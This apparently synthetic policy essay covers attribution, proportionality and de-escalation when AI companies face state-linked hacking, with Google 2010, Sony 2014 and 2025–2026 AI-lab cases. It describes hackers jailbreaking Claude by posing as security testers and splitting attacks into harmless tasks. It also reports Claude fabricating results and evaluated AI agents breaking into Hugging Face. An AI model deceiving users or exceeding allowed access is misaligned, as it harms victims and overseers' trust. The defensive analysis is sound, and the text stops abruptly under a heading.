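# How AI companies can respond to state-linked sabotage and threats without escalating conflict

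## Who attacks, who may answer, and what proportionate means

When an AI company finds an intruder in its training cluster (the linked computers on which it trains models) and suspects a foreign intelligence service, it has to act before it knows who the intruder is. For example, a contractor's account might have been opening files at night and sending traffic through rented servers in a third country. The intruder may want to copy the model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and so obtain the model, or may want to keep a way back in for later sabotage. The company can lock the account, call the authorities, publish what it found, drop customers and go to court. It has no right to act as a military force, and a clumsy response could worsen a dispute between two governments that have armies.

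The example is invented but plausible. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Washington AI policy think tank IAPS, describes AI data centres as likely targets of both theft and sabotage by China and Russia. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. The contractor in the example might have used a false identity, come under pressure after being hired, or simply lost a password.

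### How close the attacker stands to a state

A state-linked actor is a person or group that belongs to a state, takes direction from it, or acts with its support or tolerance. These relationships differ greatly, and a state's tolerance of an attacker is far from an act of war.

Attackers differ in how close they are to a state. The closest are state organs, such as intelligence agencies and military cyber commands, which don't always use their own names. In November 2023 Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the country's armed forces, used the activist-sounding name CyberAv3ngers when they broke into the controllers of a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced it to operate manually, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Next are directed contractors, which are private firms or hackers that a state tells what to do. Supported groups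 get money, tools or training from a state but choose their own operations. Tolerated criminals are gangs that the local police could arrest but don't. The most distant are lone sympathisers, who share a government's cause and may never have spoken to an official.

These distinctions are often unclear in real cases. The American Security Project also mentions hackers "associated with" Ukraine's security service who claimed in 2024 to have wrecked a data centre that served Russian military and energy operators. "Associated" could mean that the service ordered the attack, helped with it, or only knew about it.

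Many intruders have no link to any state. *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) identifies the people who reached OpenAI's private code as researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI doing security testing. In July 2026, the intruders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment on that incident. The American Security Project considers American residents more likely than agents of a foreign state to physically attack data centres inside the United States.

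Investigators used to treat a patient, expensive intrusion as a sign of a government, because few others could afford one. Skill is now much weaker evidence, so a company that finds a very capable intruder in its training cluster has learned rather little about who it is. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, reported the company's view that a single person with AI can now work at a level that once took a state. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for breaking into networks. According to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*, the FBI said that attackers with limited expertise could use the tool against several organisations at once, and that some had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

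### Three kinds of attribution

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an attack, with a stated degree of confidence. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three activities that the word covers. The study came out of a working group of Chinese and European lawyers, which makes their points of agreement useful.

Technical attribution is forensic work on an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. The Dutch government's definition covers both the likely perpetrator and how certain the investigators can be. Companies can do this kind of attribution, at least in part. In September 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found activity that aligned with a hacking group known as Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies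 had already attributed the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The conclusion that the hackers were Russian spies therefore holds only if the company correctly matched the activity to the group and the intelligence agencies correctly matched the group to the SVR.

Political attribution is a government's public declaration of who is responsible, made when it serves some purpose. Canada's stated position, in a collection maintained by the CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre in Tallinn, is that states need not publish the basis for an attribution or accuse anyone at all. News of a breach at the CIA came out on 24 November 2026, when the attackers' identity was still unclear. Reports linked the breach to ARTEX, a tool written by a Chinese engineer, but anyone can download it, so its origin is weak evidence about who used it. The Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached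 US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reported that by early December unnamed US officials considered China-linked hackers "most likely" responsible for a run of breaches at US agencies. President Trump's comment was "We spy on China, they spy on us," which suggests that a government may not take up a company's accusation.

Legal attribution means treating conduct as the state's own under international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, set out the law in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), and courts and governments widely accept the rules on attribution as binding custom. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of the state's international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs to the state, and that conduct remains attributable when an officer exceeds orders.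 Article 5 adds private bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, which could include a security firm contracted for national cyber defence.

For everybody else the main rule is article 8. It covers people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". Chen and colleagues treat these as three separate routes:

- Instructions: the state orders or requests the particular operation. If the hacker goes beyond the instructions, the excess is the hacker's own, whereas an officer's excess remains the state's.
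- Direction: the state leads the group over a period of time without spelling out each act.
- Control: on the majority view this means effective control of the specific operation from start to finish, including the power to make it fail.

The control test, which is demanding, comes from the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, the rebels who fought Nicaragua's government. The court held that even a decisive American role in this support, along with help in choosing targets and planning, did not by itself make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court did find that the United States' own support for the rebels violated the rule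 against intervention. A state that equips hackers might likewise violate international law by doing so, even if the hack is not legally its act.

A minority of lawyers prefer a looser test, "overall control", from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It is met when a state supports an organised armed group and helps to plan its activities. The test is attractive for cyber cases because states can deliberately keep their involvement below the stricter test's threshold. But the tribunal designed it for organised armed groups, and a loose collective of hackers may not be organised enough to qualify. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to call overall control the law for cyber operations.

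The stricter test attributes to a state the acts of its organs, and those of directed contractors if someone can prove the instructions or the control. It usually excludes supported groups. It also excludes tolerated criminals and sympathisers, because funding, harbouring and encouragement don't suffice, unless the state later adopts the act as its own under article 11. Many people will find this too generous to governments that shelter hackers. Jason Healey argued in a 2012 paper for the Atlantic Council that policymakers often need to know who is to blame more than who did it, and that they should hold nations responsible for major attacks from their territory. His proposed scale of state responsibility runs from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated", and TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012), a post on a security blog, recommends it. The scale is a good tool for governments,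 but a company that used it would risk accusing a government of something that the government neither ordered nor knew about.

The company in the example has logs, malware and server addresses. Any proof that a state instructed the attacker would be in other people's messages, which only an intelligence service is likely to see. IAPS recounts that after a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI judged that the attacker was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government, and did not notify the authorities. That judgement may well have been right, but OpenAI made it without the authorities, who were best placed to check it.

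### Three tests of proportionality

A response is proportionate if it does no more than what is justified by the injury and the lawful aim of stopping it. How this is measured depends on which body of law applies.

Criminal law in most countries allows reasonable force against an attack that is under way or about to begin. The force must be necessary to stop the attack and not excessive for the danger as the defender understood it at the time. Once the danger is over, further force is revenge and no longer justified. If the intruder were standing in the server hall, a guard could block the door and perhaps hold the person for the police, but a beating afterwards would be a crime. The company hardly needs self-defence law inside its own network, since it may lock accounts and unplug cables on machines it owns. But the rented server abroad belongs to a hosting firm and may hold the data of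 uninvolved customers, and wiping it might not recover any files the intruder has already copied elsewhere. Self-defence law developed to protect people and buildings, and it offers weak justification for breaking into a computer, which US law forbids even to the victim of a hack.

Between states, the gentlest answer is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as expelling diplomats. It breaks no obligation, so it needs no prior wrong and no legal attribution. Countermeasures need both. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make another state stop, and articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's text fence it in:

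- Only "an injured State" may take one, only against the state responsible, and only to bring that state back to its obligations (article 49). Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- It consists of suspending the injured state's own obligations for the time being, where possible in a way that allows them to resume.
- It may not involve force or affect fundamental human rights (article 50).
- It must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", given the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake (article 51).
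- The injured state must first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights (article 52). It must stop once the other state complies (article 53).

Article 54 leaves open what lawful measures other states may take.

Under these rules, the company's home government would have to handle the response to an intrusion into the training cluster. It would have to show that the intruder's conduct was legally attributable to another state and identify the obligation that state broke. The second step is harder for plain spying, because many lawyers doubt that espionage as such violates international law. Sabotage of the cluster would make a stronger case. If the government established both points, it might suspend some treaty commitment, or disrupt the servers behind the intrusion for as long as the intrusion lasted. Under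 article 39, the victim's negligence also counts when states settle reparation, so a company's careless security could weaken its country's claim.

Self-defence under article 51 of the UN Charter is the only one of the three that can justify military force by a state. It requires an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice treated it as well-established custom that the response must be necessary and proportional to that attack. Copying files, however valuable, is not an armed attack on any common reading. Disabling the cooling and starting a fire that killed people might count as one, if the damage were on the scale of a bombing. No state could lawfully respond with force on the facts of the example.

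The tests for proportionality differ. A criminal court looks at the danger facing the defender. A state taking countermeasures must weigh the injury it has suffered, while a state using force in self-defence is limited by the armed attack and by what is needed to end it. Under none of these tests does the theft of a model justify taking something of equal value.

### A company beside an armed force

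| | Company | Armed force |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Control of its own property and accounts, contract, the courts, reasonable force in an emergency | Orders from a government, which may use force within the UN Charter and the laws of war |
| Access to intelligence | Its own logs, hired investigators, whatever governments and other firms share | Intercepts, agents, allied services |
| Immunity | None; staff may face prosecution at home and abroad | Soldiers in a war between states have protection from prosecution for lawful acts of war |
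| Duties | To shareholders, staff and customers at once | To the government and the law, with troops who accept danger as part of the job |
| Power to negotiate | Can talk for itself, within sanctions law; cannot bind its government | None of its own beyond local truces, but its government can trade concessions and sign treaties |

The shortage of intelligence is perhaps the hardest to fix. A firm can hire former spies, but they don't bring their old access to intelligence with them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, thinks the labs would need classified threat assessments from the government. Companies' sharing of information with the government is also patchy. In June 2026 the American Security Project found that no US agency was responsible for leading a national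 response to an attack on a data centre, and that operators rarely report physical intrusions because nothing obliges them to. The 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share warnings lapsed in September 2025, and its temporary extension ran only to 30 September 2026. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no company can defend against these threats alone, because weaknesses in one model spread to the products built on it.

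A company's duties also conflict. Anthropic has had public shareholders since its stock-market listing in November 2026, and they can lose money both from a theft and from the news of it. Customers want the service to keep running, while investigators want to shut machines down. A foreign intelligence service may follow employees home. IAPS argues that a firm is likely to spend too little on preventing a breach because it does not bear all the harm to national security and its competitors.

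The row on legal authority raises another risk, because the rules for attributing an attack to a state also apply to a company's response. If officials instruct a company to break into a foreign server, article 8 can make the break-in an act of the company's own state. If the company acts unasked, the law will probably not attribute the break-in to the state, but the foreign government can't see the company's internal emails and may assume that the state ordered it. That assumption can lead to escalation, a rise in the severity or scope of a conflict, even if nobody intended it.

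### Deterrence and the five kinds of response

Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail or to gain little, while deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with consequences afterwards. Denial suits companies well because it works even when they don't know who the attacker is. Terabytes of model weights are hard to move out of a building unnoticed, and monitoring and limiting outgoing traffic makes theft harder for any intruder. Punishment requires knowing who the attacker is and making a credible threat. Finlay and Payne observe in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that even a state often cannot respond in practice until it knows where a threat comes from. Companies can sue attackers or close their accounts, but this probably matters less to an intelligence officer with a salary and a government behind him than to a criminal.

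De-escalation means steps that lower the chance or severity of the next attack, such as restraint, private contact or giving the other side a way to stop. A victim can de-escalate without tolerating the intrusion by removing the intruder quietly and not making a public accusation that the evidence doesn't yet support.

A company in this position has five kinds of response:

- Contain: lock the account, isolate the machines, change the keys, and keep the evidence.
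- Report: tell the police, the security services and other firms that may be next.
- Name the attacker: publish an attribution, with its degree of confidence.
- Refuse service or withdraw: close the attacker's accounts, or leave a country or a site that has become too dangerous. A refusal of service is the nearest thing a company has to retorsion.
- Strike back: enter or damage the attacker's systems, or use force against people.

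A company that finds an intruder in its training cluster is justified in containing and reporting the intrusion in the first hour, whoever the intruder is. It needs much better evidence to name a state, and to strike back it would need evidence and legal authority that it almost certainly lacks. The best order for the other responses depends on how attackers have reacted to them in practice.

Incidents can be compared on that point by what the company knew about the attacker and when, what the company did, what governments did, and what the attacker did next. The last is usually the hardest to establish, since an attacker who goes quiet may have given up, moved to another target or hidden better. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, was part of a campaign that kept access to US communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years before US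 officials described it in February 2024.

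## Google in 2010 and Sony Pictures in 2014

Most of the recent attacks on AI companies are too new for anyone to know what the attackers did next. The break-in that Google announced in January 2010 and the wrecking of Sony Pictures' computers in November 2014 have been on record long enough to give some idea. Neither company was guarding the weights of a large AI model, and the attackers had no AI tools. But both companies had to respond before anyone had proved who the attacker was, and governments reacted partly in public. AI companies also have reason to fear both kinds of harm. Google had secrets stolen, while Sony had its computers wrecked and its data exposed, and was then threatened.

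### The break-in at Google

In mid-December 2009 Google found that intruders had entered its corporate network and stolen intellectual property, in a campaign security researchers call Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), a post of 12 January by its chief legal officer, David Drummond, described a sophisticated attack from China that had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. A primary goal seemed to be access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders had apparently got into only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but not the text of any email. Google had also discovered that, separately from the break-in, outsiders were routinely getting into the accounts of dozens of advocates for human rights in China, most likely through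 phishing or malware on the users' own computers.

The theft may have been more serious than the post suggested. In April, CBS News' *Google Hackers Accessed Passwords, Report Says* relayed a claim that the hackers had taken a program that controlled access to most of Google's services. The claim came from an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation, and Google declined to comment on it specifically. If the claim is true, the intruders could search their copy of the program for weaknesses for years after losing access to Google's systems, and a developer whose model weights are stolen faces the same problem.

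Google's first steps were containment and reporting, neither of which required it to know who the attacker was. It changed its infrastructure based on what it had learned, began to notify the other companies and worked with the US authorities. Helft and Markoff (2010), in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*, reported that Google was also warning activists whose accounts might have been compromised before it publicly threatened to leave China.

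### The server in Taiwan

According to The New York Times' *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010), Google also took the riskier step of getting into a machine in Taiwan that it thought the intruders were working from. Its engineers saw evidence there of attacks on Google and at least 33 other companies, including the software firm Adobe and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. They then alerted American intelligence and law enforcement officials.

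The description of what the engineers saw comes from one unnamed government consultant who had spoken with the investigators. The newspaper also interviewed Google engineers and wrote that they conceded that even "taking over the Taiwan server" had not produced airtight evidence. That comes close to confirmation, but it is the reporters' paraphrase. Google's own posts of January and March 2010 don't mention a server in Taiwan. The Washington Times (2010) gave a different but compatible story of how the company learned of the attack, in which an activist in New York complained that somebody else was using his email account, and the unknown user's trail led to Taiwan.

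So the attack very probably ran through Taiwan, and Google probably entered a machine there. None of these accounts explains how the engineers got in, whether the owner agreed, or whether any official knew beforehand. Those facts determine whether the engineers broke the US ban on hacking back.

The owner of the machine Google looked into may well have been another victim. Chao (2010), in *Google attacks used addresses based in Taiwan*, relayed a report that five of the six internet addresses used in the attacks belonged to Era Digital Media, a Taiwanese entertainment provider, and the sixth to a financial software firm. Era's representatives said they were not aware of the matter. Nobody has shown that the machine belonged to either firm, but if it did, Google's engineers had entered the computer of a company that had done nothing to them.

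If the consultant was right, the access gave Google a much better idea of how many other victims there were, which is valuable when those victims don't yet know. It didn't tell Google who the attacker was. One Google executive told the newspaper that it took only a few seconds to see that the real origin was on the Chinese mainland. The engineers doubted that anyone but a state could run something so broad and well organised, but they couldn't prove that the Chinese government was responsible. Investigators, including people from the US National Security Agency, later followed the trail to two Chinese schools. The Deccan Herald noted that this raised the possibility that some of the attacks came from China but not from its government, or even that the people behind them weren't Chinese. James Lewis, a researcher who had advised the White House on cybersecurity, thought the Chinese government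 had been caught in the act but said that the case would not hold up in court.

Google publicly claimed only what this evidence supported. It said the attack came from China but did not accuse the Chinese government. Most readers still concluded that the government was responsible, but Google never had to defend a claim it couldn't prove, and Beijing could respond without answering a formal charge.

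### The end of censored search

In the same post, Google said it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine, google.cn, which it had censored since launching it in 2006, as Chinese law required. It said it would talk to the Chinese government about running an unfiltered search engine within the law, and accepted that it might have to close google.cn and perhaps its Chinese offices.

The US government responded cautiously. President Obama's spokesman said the president supported Google's decision not to censor. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, discussed the breach with a Chinese diplomat, and an official promised a formal diplomatic protest within days. But two days after Google's announcement, Obama had not commented publicly on the intrusion, and the White House had not publicly demanded that China investigate. The New York Times attributed this caution to uncertainty about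 who was responsible and worry about confronting China without strong evidence. China's foreign ministry said only that online services in the country must follow the law.

The talks didn't produce an unfiltered google.cn. York (2010) observed in *Google.cn Redirects to Hong Kong...For Now* that Google had left itself few choices: it could send users to a site outside the mainland or stop offering a Chinese service. On 22 March it began redirecting them to its Hong Kong site. In a post that day, Google (2010) said that the Chinese government had treated self-censorship as a "non-negotiable legal requirement" throughout the discussions. The company kept its research work in China and planned to keep a sales team there. Beijing called the move "totally wrong", according to The Japan Times' *Google ends Web censorship*.

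In June officials threatened to revoke Google's licence to operate in China. Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) reported that the company compromised by replacing the automatic redirection with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site. Google kept its promise to stop censoring results itself, but the benefit to users in China was limited. Human Rights First's *Google and China* noted that the Chinese government could still censor certain results, and did.

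The withdrawal was an odd response to a break-in because it mainly hurt Google and did no obvious harm to the hackers. Google's Chinese rival Baidu gained the most commercially. According to China Digital Times, Baidu's American shares had risen by about 50 percent since Google first said it might leave.

Google also tied the break-in to a dispute over Chinese law. A government behind a hacking campaign can stop it quietly and keep denying that it existed, but Beijing could not quietly stop enforcing its censorship rules against the best-known internet company in the world. Google may have been right to refuse to censor, and its reasons went well beyond the hack. But a company that mainly wants the intrusions to stop should probably ask for that alone, because the other side can grant it without losing face.

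Google said in both its January and March posts that executives in the United States had made the decisions. It added in January that employees in China had neither known about them nor been involved, and in March that those employees could not and should not be held responsible. This is worth copying, because Google gave up nothing by saying it and may have given some protection to the employees, whom the Chinese authorities could reach most easily.

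### The attack on Sony

Sony Pictures had less time than Google to decide how to respond. In late November 2014, attackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace stole large quantities of its data and used malware to make thousands of its computers inoperable. The company took its entire network offline, and within hours it called the FBI. In *Update in Sony Investigation*, a statement published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI later said the quick call had helped it identify the source of the attack.

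The attackers then released embarrassing emails, scripts and other internal papers they had stolen, and employees received threatening messages. The dispute was over *The Interview*, a comedy about a CIA plot to kill the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, which Sony planned to release on Christmas Day. The hackers threatened attacks on cinemas that screened it and invoked the memory of 11 September 2001 (Stumme, 2014, *US accuses North Korea of Sony hack*). The major cinema chains said they would not show the film, and Sony cancelled the release. Within days Sony partly reversed its decision and released the film around Christmas, online and in a smaller number of cinemas.

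The cinema chains dropped the film before Sony cancelled its release, and a studio can't make cinemas show a film, so it is a little unfair to say simply that Sony gave in. But the later release shows that Sony had other ways to reach an audience, which it had not used when it first cancelled.

Obama thought Sony had made a mistake. In the White House's *Remarks by the President in Year-End Press Conference* (2014), he expressed sympathy for the company, which had suffered damage and whose employees had received threats. But he worried about the precedent. If threats could stop a satirical film, the next target might be a documentary or a news report, and producers might begin to censor themselves. He wished Sony had spoken to him first.

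His argument about precedent is good, but he was not in Sony's position. If the film had opened and somebody had attacked a cinema, the audience would have been hurt, and the cinema chains and the studio would have been sued. A government that wants companies to stand firm for the public good can reasonably tell them how credible it thinks a threat is and help protect the people at risk. AI companies whose staff received threats in 2026 faced a similar choice.

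### Was it North Korea?

The day before the FBI published its conclusion, a reporter asked the White House whether North Korea was responsible. Press Secretary Josh Earnest declined to say while the investigation was under way (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest*, 2014). Sony had therefore made its first decision about the film before there was any public finding on who was threatening it.

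On 19 December the FBI said it had enough information to hold the North Korean government responsible, and gave three technical grounds. The malware that deleted Sony's data shared lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods with malware the FBI knew North Korean actors had written. Internet addresses written into the malware had communicated with addresses belonging to known North Korean infrastructure. The tools also resembled those used in a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media outlets, which the FBI also attributed to North Korea. The FBI said it had further evidence but could not share it without exposing its sources and methods. North Korea denied involvement.

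Many security researchers were not convinced that North Korea was behind the Sony attack. The security firm Norse said its own analysis pointed to disgruntled employees, and that North Korea had merely praised the attack after it became public. Others questioned the technical evidence. Scot Terban, a security blogger, looked up the addresses written into the malware and found widely used proxy servers, which pass on other people's traffic, and one compromised computer in New York. Many different hackers could have used machines like these.

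James Comey (2015), in *Addressing the Cyber Security Threat*, a speech he gave as FBI director on 7 January, used newly declassified evidence to answer critics who doubted that North Korea was behind the Sony attack. He said the Guardians of Peace usually sent threats and posted statements through proxies, but had several times connected directly by mistake, from IP addresses that only North Koreans used. The FBI's behavioural analysts had compared the group's writing with that from earlier North Korean attacks and judged that the same people wrote both. A team from across the intelligence agencies had looked for another explanation and found none. Comey said he had "very high confidence" in the conclusion and that the critics did not have the facts he had.

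This persuaded few of the sceptics. The Christian Science Monitor's *After Comey's speech, critics still unconvinced by the FBI's Sony hack theories* collected their replies. Brian Honan, an Irish security consultant, said that addresses can be faked, that somebody else can take over the computers behind them, and that in his experience no address is guaranteed to be used by only one party. Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure asked how the FBI knew that the hackers had sent the emails. Terban wanted to see the logs, since North Korea already knew what was in them. Dmitri Alperovitch, whose firm CrowdStrike had followed the same North Korean hackers for years, said he had always been certain that North Korea was responsible. He thought the speech was meant mainly to warn hostile states that the United States could identify an attacker quickly, and less to persuade the sceptics.

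The published evidence did not prove that North Korea attacked Sony, as critics said, but it made North Korea the likeliest culprit by some distance, provided that the FBI was describing it accurately. Each public clue had an innocent explanation, but each needed a different one, and somebody trying to frame North Korea would have had to copy its code, use its addresses and imitate its writing. Outsiders couldn't check the FBI's descriptions, and a company in Sony's place would also have had to take much of the evidence on trust. Such a company can reasonably repeat the finding as the government's, but presenting it as its own would mean vouching for evidence that it has never seen.

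### What the US government did

Obama had promised to "respond proportionally", at a time and in a manner of his choosing. His public response was *Executive Order 13687* (Obama, 2015), which authorised new sanctions on North Korea on 2 January 2015. The order cites the cyber attack alongside violations of UN resolutions and serious human rights abuses. It allows the Treasury to freeze the American assets of any North Korean government agency, any government or ruling party official, and people who support or act for them. The Treasury doesn't have to show that those it sanctions had anything to do with hacking.

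The first list supports this. It named the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence service that Washington said ran North Korea's cyber operations. It also named two companies in the arms trade, which were already under sanctions, and ten people who worked for them. According to Reuters' *U.S. slaps more sanctions on North Korea after Sony hack* (2015), senior officials conceded that the people and organisations named were not directly implicated in the hack. Reuters also noted that earlier sanctions had had limited effect because North Korea is so isolated and its economy so small.

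The sanctions were a restrained response to an attack that had crippled a large company. They carried little risk of escalation, but they also gave Pyongyang little reason to change course, because North Korea had lived with American sanctions since the 1950s. SecurityWeek reported that the White House called them "the first aspect of our response". If there was also a covert part, its size and effect can't be judged from the public record.

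The criminal case came much later, in September 2018, when American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with conspiring in the Sony attack and several others. PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reported that he was believed to be in North Korea, so a trial was unlikely. The complaint supported the FBI's conclusion with a named suspect and a long list of allegations, which made the theory of a disgruntled employee harder to maintain. No defence lawyer has tested those allegations in court.

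### Whether the attackers stopped

The complaint is also the best evidence on deterrence, and it is discouraging. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* blames a single hacking team for the attack on Sony, the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers around the world. If the prosecutors are right, the team went on to larger operations within about two and a half years of being publicly blamed for the Sony attack and seeing its government sanctioned.

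Comey had hoped for a better result. He planned to arrest hackers where possible and otherwise to "call out the conduct", and he said in another speech that the FBI believed such behaviour could be deterred. The case for his view is that the later attacks were of a different kind. The team stole money and spread ransomware, whereas at Sony the attackers had tried to silence a company. Perhaps the American response, or the fact that the film came out after all, persuaded North Korea that threatening studios wasn't worth the trouble. It is just as possible that getting money mattered more to North Korea than stopping comedies. We can't tell from the later attacks which explanation is right, because both predict them.

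The question is even harder to answer for Google, because nobody has publicly proved who the intruders were, so there is no particular group whose later behaviour could be checked. Chinese state-linked hacking of American targets did continue. In his 2015 speech Comey pointed to the indictment of five members of the Chinese military for stealing from American companies, though some of that theft may have predated Google's announcement. Volt Typhoon's long-running intrusion into American infrastructure came later. Google's withdrawal of its search engine didn't end such campaigns, nor could one company's withdrawal be expected to. Whether it made anyone more careful about attacking Google is unknown. The company's repairs to its own network may have done more to protect it, but outsiders usually can't count attacks that fail or never start.

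Google acted before the US government did, named China and gave up some of its own business, while Washington's response was mostly quiet. Sony said little about who was responsible, and the US government named North Korea and imposed the penalty. This was safer for Sony, because it didn't have to prove anything against a nuclear-armed government or choose the punishment, but it depended on a president who wanted to take up the case. Google had weaker evidence against a much more powerful country, and the US government responded with a diplomatic protest.

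Neither dispute turned into an armed conflict, and no government appears to have treated either company's conduct as an act of war. That is mildly reassuring about public statements, withdrawal and sanctions. It is much weaker evidence about entering foreign computers, because Google never publicized what it did in Taiwan, and the reported target was a machine the attackers had been using rather than one belonging to the Chinese state.

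## Account bans, public attribution and shared warnings by AI labs, 2025–2026

Google apparently had to enter someone else's machine in Taiwan to find out who else the intruders had attacked. Hackers now run parts of their operations through AI labs' models, so a lab can sometimes identify the targets from its own logs. It can also lawfully interrupt those parts of an operation by closing the hackers' accounts. American labs closed such accounts repeatedly between late 2025 and autumn 2026, and they often announced who they thought was responsible.

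### The group Anthropic calls GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

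The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes made up results, including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

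Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it persisted. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts one by one warns the attackers that they have been noticed. But waiting until the investigation was complete would have let them keep attacking other people's networks, and a lab should not take that risk on behalf of strangers.

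Notifying victims probably did more good than banning accounts. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusion succeeded. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder who already has access to a bank's systems, and the bank can only remove the intruder if it knows about the break-in.

On 13 November Anthropic publicly attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This went further than Google had in 2010, when it blamed China but not the Chinese government. The term "state-sponsored" doesn't specify how closely the group was tied to the state. Anthropic called the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, but didn't explain in its report how it linked the group to a state.

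Some outside security researchers complained that the report contained no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that others could use to check the attribution or search their own networks for the same intruders. The complaint is fair. The attackers relied mostly on freely available tools, so there may have been little distinctive malware to publish, but their accounts must have connected from some network addresses. Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. If that information included indicators, it helped the recipients, but not organisations that were left out, such as a hospital or a small supplier.

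Nobody outside the group can say what it did next. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, and the hackers may have moved to another company's model or one they can run themselves.

### When the attacker is a commercial rival

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill another lab's model by sending it millions of questions and training on the answers. This may give the competitor much of the model's capability without access to its weights.

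In February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese AI labs of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It expressed high confidence in each attribution, and this time it gave some of its reasons:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Grounds for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers at the lab |
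| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's product plans |

OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier in a memo to a US House committee. The News quoted OpenAI's claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the traffic came from.

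This evidence suggests that employees of Chinese labs copied American products to improve their own, which breaches Anthropic's terms of service and perhaps some laws. None of it suggests that the Chinese government instructed them to. Beijing has a good deal of influence over Chinese companies, but that falls well short of effective control.

A case from September shows how easily a company's conduct can be mistaken for a state attack. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* relayed Anthropic's claim that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as its own. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. If the account is right, Moonshot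 had deceived this user into thinking they were using a Chinese chatbot, though a reader could easily conclude that the Chinese army was attacking Anthropic.

Measures that deter a commercial rival are less likely to deter an intelligence service. A rival copies a model because copying is cheaper than research, so it should lose interest once copying becomes expensive. It also has customers and business partners who may care about a lawsuit. An intelligence service that wants one particular secret will accept far higher costs and has no sales to lose.

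People also disagree about how wrong the copying is. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) noted that critics could accuse the American labs of having trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. It also relayed a claim that the American lab Thinking Machines had used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. None of this justifies opening fraudulent accounts, which is Anthropic's strongest complaint.

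### What refusing service achieved

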